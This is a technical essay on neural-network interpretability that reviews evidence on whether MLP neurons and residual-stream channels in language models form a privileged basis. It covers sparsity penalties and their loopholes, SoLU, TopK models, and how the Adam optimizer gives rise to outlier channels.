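In a language model, the natural place to look is the hidden layer of each MLP, just after the nonlinearity. Arora and colleagues asked how many of these neurons it takes to explain subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Harder sentences have a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

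They looked for a circuit, a small set of internal units that is enough to produce the behaviour. They scored each unit by how much it contributes to the difference between the two verbs' logits, and the highest-scoring units formed the circuit. To test the circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with its average value over the dataset. A good circuit preserves nearly all of the logit difference after this replacement, and removing only the circuit should make the difference disappear.

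The comparison was between the activations of an MLP's hidden neurons and the same MLP's output. A matrix produces the output by projecting those activations down into the residual stream, where no nonlinearity fixes the axes. Earlier work had mostly used the output as its baseline and concluded that neurons were much less sparse than SAE features.

With Integrated Gradients, a standard scoring method, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of output coordinates, though SAE features still did slightly better than the neurons. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which scores neurons after replacing the nonlinearities with linear approximations. About 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results, as good as the SAE circuits. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, each counted separately at every token position. The same pattern appeared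 in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and when the researchers chose the circuit without matched pairs of sentences.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the hidden neurons do better because the nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis. That is plausible, but the hidden neurons and the MLP outputs differ in more than their axes. The projection between them maps 14,336 neurons per layer to 4,096 channels, so it isn't a rotation. The high-scoring output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the high-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model. The factor of 100 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the neuron axes.

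Randomly rotating the hidden activations would be an easy way to test whether the neuron axes keep circuits small. A neuron's RelP score is the change in its activation between two inputs, multiplied by the gradient, which measures how strongly the logit difference depends on that activation. If Δh is the vector of changes and g the vector of gradients, the scores add up to the dot product Δh · g. Rotating both vectors redistributes the scores but leaves their total unchanged. For example, if Δh = (2, 0) and g = (3, 0), the scores are 6 and 0. After a 45-degree rotation they are 3 and 3, so the circuit needs two units instead of one. If the circuits grew much larger after a random rotation of all 14,336 neurons in each layer, we would know that the axes were responsible for their small size. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with other parts of the model and with SAEs, but not with rotated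 neurons.

Their case studies give some independent support. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they traced 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with clear descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing one neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

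However, the researchers hand-picked those 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions, and they also excluded 12 neurons that were active on every task. The experiment shows that some neurons have a readable role in the computation, but not what share of all neurons do.

### How many neurons have one meaning?

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the 90% figure a rough pointer and says it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

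Estimates for older models had been far lower. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has now examined a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model and thinks that about 70% have one main meaning. The model hasn't changed, so the difference must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. Zvi Mowshowitz warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

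#### The cat and car neuron

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a single meaning. Cammarata now describes the Inception v1 neuron for cat faces and car fronts as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

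Other cases are harder to unify. One language-model neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows related offshoots during training, and contrasts it with superposition, where the features that share a neuron are unrelated. The distinction matters for a sparsity penalty because, if offshoots explain most of the apparent mixing, the penalty has less to untangle, and separating "diy" from "do it yourself" would bring little benefit.

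Cammarata's experiments on Inception v1 also suggest that the nonlinearity isn't enough by itself to line features up with neurons. The original model had elementwise nonlinearities, and therefore a privileged basis, throughout, but almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After architectural changes designed to help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data and no penalty on the neurons.

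#### Predicting what a neuron will do

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), by Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire, followed the essay with more systematic measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these MLPs on every pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

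A random rotation would spread each activation vector over all its entries in a roughly Gaussian pattern. We estimate that the largest 7.8% of the entries would then contain about 38% of the vector's squared length, so removing the others would discard about 62%. It would be surprising if the loss then rose by only 2.9%. The result is therefore indirect evidence that the neurons are a much better basis than random directions for describing activity with few numbers, although another rotation might do better.

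Sparse activity isn't necessarily interpretable, so Tigges and colleagues also tested descriptions of neurons that AI agents wrote by running experiments. Given only a description, a separate model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For strong activations, a simulation based on the description repaired 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

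Random text is an easy contrast, so a description as vague as "legal documents" would pass the test for a neuron that responds only to one clause in a lease. The simulation is stricter because it has to reproduce the activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues found that the stronger an activation was, the more the model depended on it and the more precisely they could describe it. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

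#### What a neuron adds to the stream

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic alignment blog, November 2026) starts instead with what neurons contribute to a model's output. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

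One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows why a neuron's output matters as well as its inputs. It promotes the token "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automated description based on them didn't mention the name.

A fixed output vector isn't unique to neurons, though. If W₂ is the matrix that follows the nonlinearity, the MLP's output is

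W₂h = (W₂Rᵀ)(Rh),

so each entry of the rotated vector Rh also multiplies one fixed vector, a column of W₂Rᵀ. Each of these columns mixes the output vectors of thousands of neurons. One would expect most of them to be much harder to read, but the 1% figure doesn't establish that, because it describes only neurons. Shone and Dunlap's companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, offers more practical evidence. Neurons chosen for their apparent meaning generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods.

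#### Is the standard too loose?

Neel Nanda objects to Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron. He also thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK, and called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that a researcher may understand part of what a neuron does and still miss a dangerous role it plays in combination with other neurons. This worry would remain even if every neuron had one clear meaning.

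A random rotation can help with the first objection because any looseness in the standard applies to both sets of directions. *Network Dissection* accepted an overlap of only 4% as a match, but the comparison was still informative because the rotated axes had to meet the same threshold. Suppose 90% of neuron poles pass Cammarata's test. If 85% of random directions also passed, the test would be too loose to tell us much about neurons. If only 10% passed, the neuron axes would clearly be special, even if Nanda were right that many neurons have more than one meaning.

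Cammarata's 90% is a figure for neurons alone, so it can't distinguish these cases. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines, but their 95% and 73% are also scores for neurons, not differences from a baseline. The difference is more useful for deciding whether to penalize neuron activations, because it measures how much better the neuron axes are than arbitrary ones, and so whether there is a good reason to push activity towards them.

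## What happens when the penalty is put on real neurons?

An MLP's hidden neurons can't rotate freely, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. A network therefore can't lower a sparsity penalty there just by changing its choice of axes. Researchers hope the penalty will change what the neurons represent, but there are easier ways to lower it. The network can shrink the activations and either enlarge the weights that multiply them or let a later normalization layer reverse the shrinkage. It can also do the same computation in a part of the network that the penalty doesn't cover.

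### Smaller activations, larger weights

Dividing a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the layer's function unchanged but reduces the neuron's L1 penalty by 99%. The neuron is still active on exactly the same inputs, so it is no sparser and no easier to interpret.

Weight decay makes this escape expensive. Suppose the neuron's incoming and outgoing weight vectors both have length 1, so their squared lengths add up to 2. After the hundredfold change the lengths are 0.01 and 100, and the squares add up to 10,000. Let a be the factor that multiplies the activation, m the neuron's average activation when a = 1, and μ the strength of weight decay. The terms that depend on a are

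λma + (μ/2)(a² + 1/a²),

and they are smallest when

λm = μ(1/a³ − a).

If the L1 term is as strong as weight decay (λm = μ), the activation shrinks by only 18%. The L1 term must be about 1,000 times as strong as weight decay to shrink it tenfold, and about a million times as strong to shrink it a hundredfold. Ordinary weight decay therefore prevents most, but not all, of this shrinkage.

Counting exact zeros is a simple way to detect rescaling, because multiplying a nonzero activation by a positive number never makes it zero. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters with ReLU, weight decay and an L1 penalty on the MLP activations. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had 5,632 neurons per layer, the recommended penalty reduced the average number active on each token from 911 to fewer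 than 30, and mean accuracy on seven tasks fell only slightly, from 46.4% to 46.2%.

Rescaling can't explain those zeros, so L1 must have changed when neurons fire. Cetin and colleagues' result shows that L1 on neurons can work without much loss in performance, but they wanted faster models and didn't measure whether the neurons had become easier to interpret.

### Measures of sparsity that ignore scale

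Another remedy is to penalize a quantity that shrinking doesn't affect. The best-known candidate is the L1 norm divided by the L2 norm, often called the Hoyer measure after Hoyer (2004). This ratio is 1 for (1, 0) and 1.41 for (0.71, 0.71), and it stays the same if either vector is divided by 100. According to *DeepHoyer* (2019), its gradient turns a vector towards the nearest axis.

*Hoyer regularizer is all you need for ultra low-latency spiking neural networks* (2022) applies the square of this ratio to networks whose units communicate in pulses. Training then enlarges entries above a threshold, the squared L2 norm divided by the L1 norm, and shrinks those below it. For the vector (3, 1), the threshold is 10/4 = 2.5, so the 3 grows and the 1 shrinks, whereas an L1 penalty would shrink both.

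The evidence for this measure comes mostly from outside language models. *Learning Low-rank Deep Neural Networks via Singular Vector Orthogonality Regularization* (2020) uses it instead of L1 to compress weight matrices, because L1 falls in proportion when all the values shrink. *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026) compares the Hoyer and L1 penalties on spiking networks that model physical systems such as a heat exchanger. At a penalty strength of 0.005, the Hoyer version had less activity and lower error than the L1 version.

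The ratio also has a loophole when it is computed across a layer's neurons. Suppose four ReLU neurons have activations (1, 1, 1, 1), which gives a ratio of 2. Shrinking three of them a hundredfold and enlarging their outgoing weights to match gives (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), with a ratio of 1.03. The layer still computes the same function, and all four neurons are still active. Scaling all the neurons by the same factor would leave the ratio unchanged, but each ReLU neuron can be scaled separately.

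Computing the ratio for one neuron across many inputs closes this loophole, because rescaling the neuron multiplies all its values by the same number. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) does this with the learned features of a separate autoencoder, to avoid "trivial shrinkage". Its version of the ratio runs from 0 for a feature active on a single input to 1 for a feature equally active on all of them. The method first subtracts a learned offset, so a feature that has the same value on most inputs counts as sparse.

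### A normalization layer can reverse the shrinkage

The normalization before each read from the residual stream cancels any change in the stream's overall size, so an L1 penalty on the stream constrains the model very little, even without any rotation.

Suppose we divide the token embeddings, and every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, by 100. The stream becomes a hundred times smaller at every depth, and its L1 penalty falls by 99%. The normalized vectors don't change, so every layer receives the same input and the model gives the same output. Weight decay doesn't prevent this, because the weights get smaller too. The main limit is the tiny constant that normalization layers add to avoid dividing by zero.

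Applying L1 after the normalization fixes the scale problem. With RMSNorm, this amounts to penalizing the Hoyer measure of the stream. But a free rotation can still lower the penalty.

#### SoLU

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues ran into the effect of normalization inside the MLP. They tried to make neurons more interpretable by changing the activation function rather than adding a penalty. They replaced GELU with

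SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

SoLU multiplies each entry by its softmax weight, which is greatest for the largest entries. The paper gives three examples, with rounded outputs:

| Input | Output of SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

In SoLU, large entries suppress small ones, and a feature spread over many neurons comes out much weaker than a feature on a single neuron. For example, (2, 2, 2, 2) is a rotated copy of (4, 0, 0, 0), so both have length 4. SoLU reduces the length of the spread vector to 1, while the aligned vector keeps a length of about 3.8. SoLU therefore favours axis-aligned features, as an L1 penalty does, but through the forward computation instead of the training objective.

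SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU restored almost all of the lost performance. From one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), the resulting models performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

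To measure interpretability, some of the researchers spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at text snippets on which it fired strongly. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing whether the model used SoLU. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the largest model's neurons might represent concepts too sophisticated to recognize in two minutes, but they don't know the cause.

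A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU had a share of interpretable neurons about halfway between those of the other two models, so the activation function can't account for the whole gain.

#### What the LayerNorm let through

The researchers inspected the activations before the LayerNorm, but the next matrix reads them after it. Softmax divides every entry by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels any common factor, so

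LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x)).

LayerNorm therefore largely undoes the suppression of spread-out vectors before they reach the next layer. For example, SoLU turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), which has length 0.52, about a seventh of the length of its output for (4, 0, 0, 0). LayerNorm turns these two outputs into (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), which both have length 2. A feature spread over two neurons can therefore look weak to a researcher examining the SoLU outputs, even though it reaches the next layer at full strength.

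Elhage and colleagues found signs that their models made use of this. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The sorting was informal and the researcher knew which examples were which, so it is weak evidence by itself. But it fits with the recovery in performance, which one would expect if the LayerNorm let the model use superposition again.

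"Softmax Linear Units" concluded that SoLU made some features easier to study and probably hid others. The researchers later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence about strong activations only. A method that pushes unrelated features into weak activations will score well on this measure.

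### Moving features beyond the penalty's reach

Penalizing only some layers creates an incentive to shift computation to the others. *TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial test of this. In every layer except the last two, its models keep only the 64 largest of the hidden state's 1,024 or 2,048 entries and set the rest to zero.

Takahashi and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each entry's activity spreads over the vocabulary. In the constrained layers of a 24-layer model, the entropy was between 6 and 7, compared with about 8 to 9.5 in most layers of an ordinary model. It rose sharply in the two unconstrained layers. A second measure, based on whether an entry's top tokens have similar meanings, showed the same pattern. They interpret the rise as the model recombining information before its output. The rise could also occur if the model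 did its less selective processing in those two layers because they were unconstrained.

Their 8-layer models show how valuable the unconstrained layers are:

| Unconstrained layers | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 19.40 |
| Last one | 17.06 |
| Last two | 16.13 |
| All eight | 14.67 |

Leaving two layers unconstrained removed about 70% of the increase in perplexity that the constraint had caused. Low entropy in the constrained layers is therefore weak evidence about the model as a whole. The result doesn't prove that particular features moved to the unconstrained layers, which would require finding the same features in both places.

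The comparison with an ordinary model also lacks a rotated baseline. The hidden state is the residual stream, so some of the gain could come simply from giving that stream a privileged basis. Takahashi and colleagues describe accuracy as competitive, but in their largest model it fell from 64% to 33% on ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-choice science questions.

An L1 penalty limits average activity over all tokens, so a network can also shift activity between tokens, using very few neurons on easy ones and many on hard ones. In Cetin and colleagues' L1 models, fragments of web links activated few neurons, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many. Even under their strongest penalty, which left less than one active neuron per layer on average, a small fraction of tokens activated several hundred. Those tokens could be as hard to interpret as before, which the average would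 not show.

### Does sparser activity give neurons a single meaning?

Neurons can still be polysemantic when a penalty works as intended, with few neurons active and no feature escaping the penalty. Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models without superposition, in some cases by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. That constraint makes superposition impossible, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things.

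They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The loss is lower when the neuron is polysemantic, so training favors that solution.

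The example depends on the cross-entropy loss that language models use. Bricken and colleagues note that with squared error, a neuron with one meaning can do as well as a neuron with several, or better. The example also depends on a shortage of neurons. If the model had a separate neuron for each of the four features, it could predict every token perfectly and would gain nothing by mixing features.

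#### Toy models with enough neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) studied a network with more neurons than features. They randomly compressed 512 sparse features into 64 numbers and trained a network with 1,024 ReLU neurons to recover the features, using squared error. Because they knew the features, they could count a neuron as having one meaning if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response across features.

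Networks with the same loss had very different numbers of neurons with one meaning, depending on the learning rate. These neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron silent unless its input is fairly strong. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with all biases near −1 and let them decay slowly towards zero until the neurons began to fire. This reliably produced networks with roughly one dedicated neuron per feature.

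The negative bias gave about as many single-meaning neurons as the best run with an L1 penalty on the neurons, with a slightly lower loss. A strong L1 penalty hurt performance on the task, while a weak one left more neurons polysemantic. The negative bias avoids this trade-off because it leaves the training objective alone and only changes which solution training finds. It still requires tuning how fast the biases decay, and on a harder task it worked only with slower decay or a higher learning rate.

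Even the best networks kept a group of 65 polysemantic neurons, about as many as the 64 numbers in the compressed input. When the compressed input had 32 numbers, there were 33 such neurons, and when it had 128, there were 130. Together these neurons computed an approximately linear function that adjusted the network's confidence in its answers. That function doesn't seem to divide up by feature, so even a very strong sparsity penalty might not give each neuron its own meaning.

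Networks that started with negative biases had a lower loss than the more polysemantic ones when there were more neurons than the 512 features, but a slightly higher loss when there were between 256 and 512 neurons. This supports the idea that networks mix features partly because they have too few neurons.

#### Small language models

*Training for Interpretability*, a 2026 post by a single author on the Substack blog hisku, compares several penalties on GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters, trained on the simple children's stories of the TinyStories dataset. The author measured a neuron's polysemanticity by how evenly its activity was spread over categories of context. The figures below are for the best or main setting of each method.

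| Method | Change in polysemanticity | Rise in perplexity (baseline 19.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Decorrelation penalty | about +15% | about 1.5 |
| L1 penalty | about −5% | 3 |
| Penalty on the polysemanticity score itself | about −20% | about 0.5 |
| Keep only the top 10% of activations | about −30% | about 0.7 |

The decorrelation penalty cut correlations between neurons by about 40%, but the neurons became more polysemantic. This is possible because mixtures of features can be uncorrelated. The essay refers only to "neuron activations" and doesn't specify whether they were in the MLP layers or the residual stream. A free rotation could have produced the drop in correlation only if they were in the residual stream.

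L1 reduced the share of active neurons from about 85% to 60%, and the author describes the surviving neurons as quieter rather than more specialized. Rescaling may explain why they are quieter, but rescaling alone would not have hurt performance, and this penalty hurt it substantially, so some useful activity must have disappeared too. L1 did much less harm in the results of Cetin and colleagues, which suggests that the harm depends heavily on the set-up, including the penalty's strength, the activation function and the size of the model.

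These results are suggestive at best. The author trained each model once and tried only two or three penalty strengths. Of the 20 neurons checked by hand in each model, 9 had a single clear meaning in the top-10% model, 5 in the baseline and 4 in the decorrelated model. The one-neuron difference between the baseline and the decorrelated model could easily be chance. About 35% of the neurons in the top-10% model never fired on the validation data. SAEs trained on that model needed fewer active features but reconstructed its activations less accurately, so some features may still have been tangled together.

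#### A wide layer with eight active neurons

The best recent evidence comes from *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), which also uses TinyStories. Its main model has five layers with 8,192 ReLU neurons each. On each token, a layer keeps its eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The layer doesn't normalize the activations before the output matrix, so weak ones can't carry hidden features as they could in SoLU.

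For each of 100 random neurons, a language model wrote a description based on the text that activated the neuron most. The model then used the description to distinguish ten new passages that activated the neuron from ten that didn't. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, narrow | 256 | None | 0.565 |
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
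| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

The third row is a control for extra width, which alone raised the score a little. The limit on active neurons raised it much more. Korznikov and colleagues also recovered 95% of the predicted word's probability with at most 50 neurons in 14 of 15 further examples, and the median was 12.

This doesn't contradict the failure that Bricken and colleagues reported, because the sparse model has 32 neurons for every residual stream channel and the stories are simple. It may have enough neurons to give most features one each. The experiment didn't include interpretability scores for narrow sparse models, which would have checked this directly. The test also favours strong activations, since it picks active passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires. The limit applies only to the MLP neurons,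 so features could still have moved into the attention layers.

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made neurons scarce by training an ordinary layer with only 1,024 of them to imitate one of the sparse layers. The imitation was fairly accurate, with an error of about 8% of the variance, but each neuron combined the roles of roughly 150 neurons in the sparse layer. One neuron responded to body parts after "own", verbs after "they", and expressions of time after "upon".

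To keep features apart, the sparse model therefore needed eight times as many neurons per layer as an ordinary model with the same loss. Across 35 models, loss depended more on width than on the number of active neurons. Reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required only about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the loss constant. Very wide layers with few active neurons also waste some capacity. With 16,384 neurons per layer and eight active, 23% of the neurons almost never fired, even though the researchers regularly restarted inactive neurons during training.

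## Does the residual stream of a trained model have preferred axes?

A transformer computes the same function in every rotation of its residual stream, but training produces one rotation and may favour some over others. If training favoured none, each feature would point in an essentially random direction. In a stream with 1,280 channels, a feature of length 1 would then add about 1/√1280, or 0.028, to a typical channel, and no channel would stand out.

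Some channels stand out in trained models. Tim Dettmers had drawn attention to this effect in large transformers, and Elhage and colleagues investigated its cause in their 2023 paper on the residual stream. They ran a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and counted a channel as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6. The number of outlier channels grew with depth, and a typical layer had between 20 and 60.

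### The kurtosis test

Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, Elhage and colleagues also wanted a general test for a privileged basis. They took the 1,280 entries of one token's activation vector, treated them as samples from a distribution, and computed the kurtosis. Without a privileged basis, the answer should be 3, for the following reasons:

1. Each feature points in a random direction.
2. One way to draw a random direction is to draw every coordinate from the same Gaussian and then rescale the vector. The entries of a feature's direction therefore look like Gaussian samples.
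3. The activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. A sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, and a Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3.

The kurtosis of the activations, averaged over many tokens, was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied one fixed random rotation to the same activations, it fell to almost exactly 3. The heavy tails are therefore specific to the model's own axes.

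A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out. Features could lie exactly on the axes and still give a kurtosis of 3 if their strengths followed a Gaussian distribution.

High kurtosis also doesn't mean that individual channels represent features. Suppose 100 of the 1,280 channels each represent one active feature with strength 1, and the other channels are zero. The kurtosis is 10.9. Now suppose one channel is always 20 and the others contain only Gaussian noise with variance 1. The kurtosis is about 74, although no channel represents a feature.

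### Normalization and rounding

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause because its mean subtraction and per-channel gains depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm that has a single gain, which removes both effects. The new model performed as well as the old one, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested rounding error as another cause. Floating-point arithmetic loses precision when it adds a small number to a much larger one, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate channels. But randomly rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, so it doesn't depend on its particular axes. Rounding could still have affected the gradients during training.

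To test that, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations. In the "shared rotation" model, the same rotation sat between the stream and every layer, so all the layers worked in one set of axes and the stream used another. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same axes.

Both models matched the ordinary model's loss, within noise, and the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3 in both. But in the shared-rotation model, the heavy tails reappeared when the researchers measured the activations in the layers' own axes, just before the first MLP matrix. With independent rotations, they found only small tails there, mostly in early layers.

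The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the layers' weights are written, and they become large only if many layers share those axes. They also seem to be a side effect of training, because models without them in the stream learned equally well. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the optimizer Adam caused them, since it was the strongest remaining influence that depends on the axes of the weights, but said they hadn't proved it.

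### Why Adam depends on the axes

Ordinary gradient descent has no preferred axes. Let W be a matrix that writes to the stream, G the gradient of the loss with respect to W, and η the learning rate. One step replaces W with W − ηG. In a rotated copy of the model, the matrix is RW and its gradient is RG, so the step gives

RW − ηRG = R(W − ηG).

After the update, the rotated model is still a copy of the original under the same rotation. This holds after every later step too, so the two models always compute the same function. Momentum, which adds up past gradients, doesn't change this, because the same rotation applies to every past gradient.

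Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, this amounts to dividing the gradient by its absolute value, which leaves only its sign, so every weight moves by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient.

For example, if two weights that write to different channels have gradients (3, 1), gradient descent moves them by (3, 1) and Adam's first step moves them by (1, 1), ignoring the minus sign and the learning rate. In a copy of the model rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients are (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again moves the weights by (1, 1). Rotated back to the original axes, this step is (1.41, 0), which is equivalent to moving only the first weight. After one step, the two models generally no longer compute the same function.

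Singh attributes Adam's dependence on the basis to its squaring of each gradient entry, since squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't cause this problem. Exactly the same changes of basis leave an L1 penalty unchanged, so Adam and L1 single out the same axes.

#### Rotated twins

Singh tested the effect by training pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair started out computing the same function and saw the same data in the same order. In one of them, Singh rotated the query and key matrices of each attention head by the same random rotation, which leaves every attention score unchanged. As a control, Singh also trained pairs that differed only by a perturbation of about one part in ten million, to see how much rounding error alone would make two models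 diverge.

With Adam, the rotated twins' logits differed about 10,000 times as much as the perturbed twins' logits at the first step. By the end of training, the product of the rotated twins' query and key matrices, which a free rotation can't change, differed by 56%. With gradient descent, the rotated twins stayed as close as the perturbed ones. They also stayed close with "scalar-Adam", a version of Adam that divides every gradient by one shared number instead of a separate number for each weight.

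These rotations were inside attention heads, but the algebra is the same for the residual stream. The experiment shows that Adam's optimization path depends on the axes, but not that this dependence produces outlier channels.

### Does another optimizer remove the outliers?

*From Attention to Activation* tests this more directly. Kaul and colleagues trained the same 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model with different optimizers. All the models in this comparison used a modified softmax that lets an attention head ignore every token, and an RMSNorm with a single gain.

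| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum, 8 times as many steps | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum, 8 times as many steps | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp, like Adam, rescales each weight's update separately. The two versions of gradient descent don't, and they produced almost no outliers. The version with momentum also had a lower perplexity than Adam, so poor training doesn't explain its low kurtosis. A 12-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories showed the same difference at equal loss. Its kurtosis was more than 100 above the Gaussian value with Adam but stayed close to that value using gradient descent with momentum, which needed about 16 times as many steps.

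OrthoAdam is a cleaner comparison with Adam because it changes only the axes, whereas gradient descent also differs in other ways. It applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step from the rotated gradient, and rotates that step back. Training was as fast as with Adam and reached nearly the same perplexity, but the outliers disappeared. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced the kurtosis on tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0, while perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

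*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in a rotated space computed from the gradients, also reduced the outliers. The paper attributes the outliers' growth mainly to effects of an update that scale with higher powers of the learning rate, which would explain why large adaptive steps matter so much.

Adam isn't the only cause, however. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but gave each channel its own gain again, the kurtosis rose to 381. With full LayerNorm it was 188. Either Adam or axis-dependent normalization seems to be enough to cause outliers by itself, which is compatible with the earlier finding that outliers survive the removal of LayerNorm's dependence on the axes when the model is still trained with Adam.

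Restoring the ordinary softmax also brought the kurtosis back up, to 323. This is harder to explain, because softmax acts on token positions, not channels. It could make one token's vector very long but shouldn't align that vector with an axis, so something else in the set-up was probably still favouring the axes.

#### Newer optimizers

Some recent models use Muon instead of Adam for most of their weights, including DeepSeek-V4, according to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026). *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of Muon. Muon adjusts step sizes along the singular directions of a whole gradient matrix, and these directions rotate with the matrix. Singh proves that Muon treats rotated copies alike, and in the twin experiment, rotated models trained with Muon drifted apart no more than perturbed ones.

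Models trained with Muon may therefore have weaker outliers, but this isn't certain, because developers usually still use Adam for the embeddings, which write directly to the stream, and many models have a separate gain for each channel. Results from older models don't show how strong the preference is in these newer ones.

### Do individual channels carry more information than random directions?

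Kurtosis detects channels with unusually large activations. A channel could also be special because of the inputs it responds to, however large its activations are. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (November 2026), de Varda and colleagues looked for such channels in 12 language models from six families, the largest with 3 billion parameters.

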